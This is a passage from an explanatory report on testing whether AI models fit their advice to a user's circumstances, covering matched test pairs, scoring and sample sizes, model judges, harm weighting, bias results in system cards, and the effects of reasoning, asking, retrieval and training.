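The right answer may also depend on how strong the cue is. The remark about the gym doesn't establish that the user has no home, so the answer key should accept a question about storage, or advice that works whether or not the user has a home. It should not give credit for stating that the user is homeless.

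### Scoring 100 pairs

Each reply needs separate scores for its decision and its wording. The decision score covers what the person would do if they followed the advice, such as leaving insulin in a hot car. The wording score covers tone, clarity and blame. Testers can't judge the decision from the explanation, since Gemini's triage advice changed with the postal code while its explanations never mentioned place or income. *MedPI* (2026), a benchmark of medical conversations, has suitable criteria, including whether medication advice is feasible given the drug's cost and availability and the patient's ability to follow the advice, and whether lifestyle advice is realistic given the patient's surroundings and resources.

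Suppose a test has 50 should-stay pairs and 50 should-change pairs, and a model passes a pair only if its decision is right in both versions. Here are three invented models, each of which gets one of the two answers right in every pair it fails:

| Invented model | Should-stay pairs passed | Should-change pairs passed | Single answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores circumstances | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 150 of 200 (75%) |
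| Reacts to everything | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Reacts selectively | 44 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 179 of 200 (89.5%) |

The first model always gives the standard answer, which is right for everyone in the should-stay pairs and for the person with the common circumstance in the should-change pairs. The second always changes its answer for the person with the uncommon circumstance, which is right in the should-change pairs but wrong in the should-stay pairs. Both answer 75% of the questions correctly and pass half of the pairs, so a single overall score can't distinguish their opposite faults. The results for the two kinds of pair need to stay separate.

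The third model's 15 failed should-change pairs also need a closer look. In nine, it might ignore the circumstance and give both people the same answer. In the other six, it might change its advice but get it wrong, for example by telling the woman to keep her insulin in the glove box.

Separate scores also show when fixing one error causes the other. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the model to ignore how patients describe their symptoms and focus only on clinical facts, test results and medical history. This could plausibly make a model less sensitive to how a patient writes. But if the model followed the instruction literally, it would also ignore the car, and only the should-change pairs would detect that.

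### How many cases a test needs

Fifty pairs are enough to reveal the flaws in the first two models, but too few to measure the third model's pass rate precisely. A result of 35 out of 50 is compatible with a true pass rate from about 56% to 81%.

Comparing two groups takes more cases. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for people with a common circumstance and 80% of the time for people with a rare one. The usual formula for the number of cases in each group is

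n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm in either direction to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the gap, so halving the gap requires roughly four times as many cases.

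Random samples rarely include enough people from small groups. If 2% of users have the circumstance, a random sample of 5,000 contains about 100 of them. Comparing these with 100 other users would detect the gap only about 52% of the time. Comparing them with all 4,900 others raises this to about 70%, still short of the target. A random sample would need about 9,800 users to include 196 from the rare group, so deliberately writing cases about that group takes much less work.

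Matched pairs can further reduce the number of cases needed, because both versions of a case share the same difficulty. If the model gets only the common circumstance right in 12% of pairs and only the rare one right in 2%, the gap is again 10 points, but about 108 pairs are enough to detect it.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. A hundred rewordings of the insulin question would measure performance on one problem precisely but show almost nothing about other problems, or about other people who live in cars. The actor experiment had the same weakness, since its 399 visits covered only four cases.

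### When the judge is also a language model

Reading thousands of replies takes people a long time, so researchers often have a language model score them. This judge may have the same blind spot as the model it is testing. If both learned from text whose writers took refrigerators for granted, the judge may give the useless insulin advice full marks.

Using several judges doesn't necessarily help, because they may all make the same mistake. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, examined 42 model judges on two sets of questions from Indian communities. For one set, three people had scored each of 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight languages. The researchers measured how closely the scores of five judges correlated with each other and with people's scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

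| What they scored | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person | Judge–person agreement relative to two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the language | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Invented content | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Whether the answer did what the task required | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the first two criteria, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but they agreed much less with the people. Their agreement with each other could therefore easily be mistaken for reliability. Averaging the scores of more judges brought them closer to the human scores, but the researchers estimate that no number of these judges would agree with people as well as one person agrees with the others. On the third criterion, which had requirements that the judges could check, averaging two judges was enough.

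In one example, someone asks in Kannada, a language of southern India, how to complain that the staff at the nearby health centre ask for money for everything. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, the models emphasize a detailed complaints procedure. People also consider that the writer may fear retaliation and will still depend on the same centre afterwards. They prefer an answer that suggests a community health worker, a local official or a joint complaint. The writer's dependence on one clinic should change the advice, and a judge that overlooks it will give the procedural answer too much credit.

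The researchers picked this example and three others by hand, and they present it as an illustration, not as evidence. The figures in the table don't measure fit with a person's circumstances either. The study's other set of questions, about health, comes closer because it includes helpfulness scores. The average correlation between judges and people there was only 0.09, but the data pools all the human raters, so it can't show how well people agreed with each other. The study is strong evidence that judges can agree for reasons people don't share, but weaker evidence that neglected circumstances are the cause.

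The results in *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) are more encouraging. A model judge agreed with the human consensus on about 84% of replies. GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the seven models tested, and agreement was almost the same for its own replies (84.8%) as for the others (84.2%). This is evidence that the judge didn't favour its own replies, but it doesn't rule out an error that all seven models share. If they all assumed that everyone has a refrigerator, the judge would make the same assumption and be equally lenient towards all of them.

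Narrow questions should reduce the risk. "Does the reply tell her to use a refrigerator?" is easier to check than "Is this good advice?", and it brings the writers' knowledge into the scoring. People who know the circumstance should also score a sample of replies from each kind of pair. A judge that agreed with them on 95% of should-stay replies and 65% of should-change replies would average 80%. That sounds acceptable, but the judge would be unreliable on the should-change replies, where reliable scoring matters most to the test.

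### Weighting errors by harm

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, propose a fairness score that gives more weight to fields where unfair answers do more harm. They tested eight models on 12 datasets and gave each dataset a weight. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health have a weight of 3, education, translation and recommendations have 2, and news summaries and general chat have 1. If s is a model's fairness on a dataset, from 0 to 1, and w is the weight, then

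HALF = 100 × Σ(w × s) / Σw

GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 on film recommendations but 0.10 on a mental health dataset, which HALF weights more heavily. Its overall HALF score was 47.6, while Claude 4 had the highest of the eight models at 60.7.

The paper reports that weighting substantially changes how the models rank, but its unweighted scores don't match its table. Claude 4's 12 results average 60.9, while the paper gives 76.3. With the unweighted averages recalculated from the table, weighting only swaps second place with third and seventh with eighth, and the models in each swap have similar scores. These results are weak evidence that weighting changes the ranking, so the case for weighting depends on the argument that harm matters.

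HALF also gives every error in a field the same weight. In a test of circumstances, forgetting to suggest a phone reminder would count as much as recommending the glove box, since both are medical advice. Weights for individual pairs would work better, similar to those Taranukhin and Shwartz propose for legal claims. Suppose errors on 10 of the 50 should-change pairs could lead to an injury, an eviction or a lost benefit, so those pairs have a weight of 3 and the other 40 have a weight of 1. Two models that each fail 10 pairs have the same pass rate, 80%, but the weighted error is 43% (30/70) for a model that fails the 10 serious pairs and 14% (10/70) for one that fails 10 minor pairs.

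The writers should set these weights and the answers before testing, and publish the unweighted results too. The people who helped choose the circumstances should also help set the weights, because a researcher might consider a missed $300 benefit payment a minor error, while someone who relies on it for rent would probably disagree.

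## Whether larger models, longer reasoning and more information help

Models have improved quickly, so some of the errors found in older studies have probably disappeared. Later models no longer favour White names in hiring, and larger ones are better at choosing the right unit for a user's country. But prejudice against African American English was stronger in larger models, GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o at ignoring patients' backgrounds in triage, and larger and newer models were not significantly fairer in Chinese criminal sentencing.

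Both improvements are in behaviour that is easy to check. A developer can compare hiring decisions for two names, or look up whether people in France use Celsius. Nobody seems to have tested several generations of models on the same should-change pairs about housing, work or legal status, so there is no direct evidence that models are getting better at them.

Larger models usually know more. *CultureScope* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on facts, customs and values from Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. On questions in Spanish about Spanish-speaking cultures, the open model Qwen2.5 scored 65.9% with 7 billion parameters, 74.5% with 14 billion and 75.3% with 32 billion. However, on questions in Chinese about Chinese culture, the 32-billion version scored only 58.6%, compared with 87.1% for the 14-billion version. The larger version is unlikely to know that much less,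 so a problem with the format of its answers may have lowered its score.

### Bias tests in recent system cards

Developers publish some of their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes BBQ, the benchmark that both ImplicitBBQ teams adapted:

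| Model | Ambiguous questions correct | Clear questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 89.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 82.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 72.4% |

These models almost never guess when the text doesn't give the answer, but they miss 10% to 28% of the questions where it does. In one clear question, a 22-year-old at a book club can't remember some members' names, and the model is asked who was forgetful. A model that answers "cannot be determined" has failed to use a stated fact about a person, which is a very simple form of the error in the insulin example. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more likely to give this answer when the correct one would confirm a stereotype, but its bias score on clear questions was only −0.91%, so avoiding stereotypes probably explains few of its errors.

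BBQ covers disability and socioeconomic status as well as age, race and gender, but only as labels that shouldn't decide the answer. The other tests in that part of the card measure political even-handedness and how the model responds to election-related requests. None of these tests checks whether advice changes correctly with a person's circumstances.

Anthropic also reports results on HealthBench. Some of the benchmark's criteria may depend on a patient's situation, but an overall score can't show how often a model misses those. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes HealthBench. None of the card's first nine chapters has a heading about bias or fairness, though a relevant test could appear under another heading. Both companies have since updated the models their cards describe, so the cards don't show what Anthropic tested in Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI in GPT-6.2 Astra.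 The frontier safety chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, which are different from bad advice to individuals.

### Longer reasoning and stereotypes

A model that reasons before answering might notice that its first guess was a stereotype, or it might use the stereotype as a premise. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, had two reasoning models write 36,000 invented patient cases, covering 18 medical conditions in the United States. They compared each group's share of the invented cases with its share of real patients. A condition counted as misrepresented if the two shares differed by more than 20 percentage points:

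| Model | Conditions misrepresented by race | Conditions misrepresented by gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67% | 67% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 67% |

The GPT-4 figures come from an earlier study with somewhat different prompts, and the difference between 67% and 78% is only two of the 18 conditions. The table is therefore better evidence that reasoning didn't solve the problem than that it made things worse. The size of the error is more worrying, because for the median condition, o3-mini overstated the share of Black patients by 44 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 by 31, compared with 15 for GPT-4.

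In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning justified its choice of patient by noting that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, without giving any figures. This can be true and still lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a disease is twice as common among Black Americans as among everyone else, and that Black Americans are 13% of the population. Their share of patients is

(0.13 × 2) / (0.13 × 2 + 0.87 × 1) = 0.26 / 1.13 = 23%

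More than three-quarters of patients are not Black. If a model writes about a Black patient 67% of the time because the condition is more prevalent among Black people, its figure is 44 percentage points too high. The prevalence claim is correct, but the model hasn't combined it with the size of the group.

The models wrote one case at a time, and a request for a single case may lead a model to write about the patient it treats as typical. Docking and colleagues partly acknowledge this weakness. Asking for 100 patients at once would better test whether a model can reproduce the variety among patients. The study also measured who appears in invented cases, not the advice real patients receive.

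A radiology study had more hopeful results. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published cases, each in eight versions that differed only in the patient's race and sex. The researchers found ten significant differences in accuracy between groups with a basic prompt, four when the prompt told the model to repeat the diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results, and none when it told the model to think step by step.

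This is weak evidence that written-out reasoning reduces bias. The researchers made 288 comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. At a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 14 significant differences, and they found 14. None were among the 96 step-by-step comparisons, where chance would produce about five. That would be unusual if the comparisons were independent, but many share the same patients, so they tend to be significant together or not at all.

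The step-by-step prompt hardly changed the accuracy gaps between racial groups. Based on the study's accuracy figures, the average gap between the best- and worst-served groups was 1.9 percentage points with the basic prompt and 1.5 with the step-by-step prompt. GPT-5 normally reasons before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask it to, so the basic prompt may not have tested the model without reasoning.

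### What reasoning can't supply

*CultureScope* shows how the benefit of reasoning varies with the subject. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Qwen3-8B had its reasoning switched on, and the difference between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, a related model that doesn't reason at length:

| Questions | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese culture, in Chinese | +5.5 | +19.5 |
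| Chinese culture, in English | +1.7 | +4.3 |
| Spanish-speaking cultures, in Spanish | +2.1 | +2.0 |
| Spanish-speaking cultures, in English | +0.7 | −3.4 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning helped more with Chinese culture because both developers trained their models on more Chinese text. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the training text. They also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longer reasoning. The Qwen comparison is better evidence about the effect of reasoning than the DeepSeek one, because the two DeepSeek models also differ in training.

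The explanation does fit the earlier results on rare facts, which separated storage from recall:

chance of using a fact = chance it is stored × chance of recalling a stored fact

Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the facts on the least-read Wikipedia pages, so reasoning could raise its chance of recalling one from about 60% to 79%. If a model had stored only 20% of the facts that matter to people who live in cars, and recalled those stored facts at the same rates as Gemini (63% without reasoning and 83% with it), reasoning would raise the share of all relevant facts it recalled from 13% to 17%. Even perfect recall would raise that share only to 20%.

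Reasoning helps a model retrieve and combine what it already knows, but it can't supply a missing fact. This largely explains why the studies' results differ. Telling models to infer a user's country first improved their choice of currency so much because they already had the relevant knowledge. Reasoning can also make answers worse if the model retrieves a stereotype or only half of a calculation. Context switching also relies on knowledge the model already has, so it can't supply missing facts either.

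Most of these findings come from older or smaller models. *CultureScope* tested GPT-4o, two DeepSeek models and several small open ones. GPT-4, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were superseded long ago, and even the radiology study used models from 2025. Today's best models probably store and recall more, so the percentages may not apply to them. But greater size and longer reasoning won't give a model facts that nobody wrote down or that the user hasn't mentioned.

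### Three ways to add what is missing

A developer can have the model ask the user, let it look up local rules and guidelines, or train it on material written with the people concerned. Each remedy addresses a different gap:

| Remedy | What it can repair | What it can't repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the user | A missing fact about this person | Not knowing what follows from the answer | Intrusion, and sensitive facts in the chat |
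| Retrieving documents | Missing or outdated rules, guidelines and services | Not noticing which documents are relevant | Partial information can mislead |
| Training on data written with the people concerned | Missing knowledge and unrealistic defaults | Facts about this particular user | Paid work, privacy and new stereotypes |

#### Asking before advising

In Vals AI's food benefit test, models gained far more from a conversation with a simulated client than from web search, although the client raised some of the useful points unprompted.

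A model that asked everyone about their housing, income, family and immigration status would be exhausting to use. One way to choose questions is to ask only when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the user has the uncommon circumstance, L is the harm if the model wrongly assumes they don't, and c is the cost of the question to each user. Suppose 2% of the people who ask about storing insulin have no refrigerator, and that bad storage advice is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary question. Then p × L is 0.02 × 100 = 2, the cost is 1, and the model should ask. If the user wants to know what HbA1c means, her housing doesn't affect the answer, so L is zero and the model shouldn't ask at all.

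Careful wording can make a question less intrusive. "Do you have somewhere cool to keep it?" requires the user to reveal less than "Are you homeless?" and is more useful, because it also covers someone whose refrigerator is broken or whose housemates throw things out. Often the model doesn't need to ask, and can add a sentence that begins "If you don't have a refrigerator", which gives the user the right advice without requiring her to disclose anything.

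Disclosing some information can be risky for the user. A migrant without legal status may reasonably not want to say so to a chatbot that keeps a history. A model could guess from a postal code or a name instead of asking, but this is profiling, and the user can't correct a guess she doesn't know about.

A disclosed fact can also affect answers where it is irrelevant. Models recommended more mental health assessments when a case described the patient as homeless, so disclosing that she lives in her car might get the woman with the insulin better storage advice but worse triage advice. An instruction to ignore her housing, like the one in the headache test, would make the storage advice worse again. A good test of a model that asks questions would therefore have her ask about HbA1c after she has disclosed her housing, and check that she gets the same explanation as anyone else.

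#### Retrieving local rules and guidelines

In *CultureScope*, Zhang and colleagues also tested prompts with zero, one, two or three added cultural facts. Models did worse with a small amount of added knowledge than with none. They did better with enough relevant facts, but the number they needed varied by model.

The study doesn't establish why this happens, but an example shows how it could happen with advice. A model might search for ways to keep insulin cool without electricity, find a page about clay pots and recommend one. If it doesn't also retrieve the East African guidelines' warning about contamination, its advice may go from useless to dangerous. Retrieving the guidelines in full would be safer than retrieving only the best-matching paragraph.

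Search results depend on which details the model includes in its query. "How to store insulin" will mostly return pages about refrigerators, while "insulin in a parked car" should return warnings about heat. A model that overlooks the car when it answers may also leave it out of the query, and the retrieved page will then appear to support the mistaken answer.

Retrieval helps most with rules that change or differ by place, such as savings limits, eviction deadlines and ambulance numbers. But a model can still misapply a rule it has found. Models did this when matching people to French residence permits, even though they had been given the legal texts. The user also has to reveal where she lives, though a country, state or city is enough for most rules.

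#### Training on data written with the people concerned

In *CultureScope*, Zhang and colleagues conclude that multilingual training doesn't guarantee cultural understanding. PolyLM-13B, a model with extra training on multilingual text, scored 45.8% on English questions about Spanish-speaking cultures, while Qwen2.5 14B scored 87.0%. The conclusion is probably true, but PolyLM is weak evidence for it. Its smaller version scored only 11.3% on a test that includes true-or-false questions, so it may often have failed to give a usable answer.

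People who have lived in a car could write more useful material, and doctors could check it, as with test questions. The study of the model fine-tuned for maternal health in Nigeria suggests that local material can bring modest gains, but it doesn't show whether those gains extend to circumstances missing from the material.

Training on one sibling puzzle barely helped with a close variant, which gives reason to doubt that training on some cases will help with others. A developer could check this by training a model on accounts from people who live in cars and shelters, then testing it with questions about people who live in tents or on boats. If only the answers about cars and shelters improve, the model has learned those cases without learning to account for what a person's home provides.

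The people who write the accounts should be paid. Even without a name, a combination of illness, town and type of vehicle may be enough to identify one of them, and removing one person's contribution from a model after training is hard.

A small group of contributors can create a new stereotype. If 30 of 40 contributors get their insulin from the same charity, the model may start to treat everyone who lives in a car as a charity's client. Contributors should therefore come from different places and disagree where their experiences differ. Facts that change often, such as a shelter's opening hours, belong in a document the model can retrieve, because a model trained on the old hours may keep giving them after they change.
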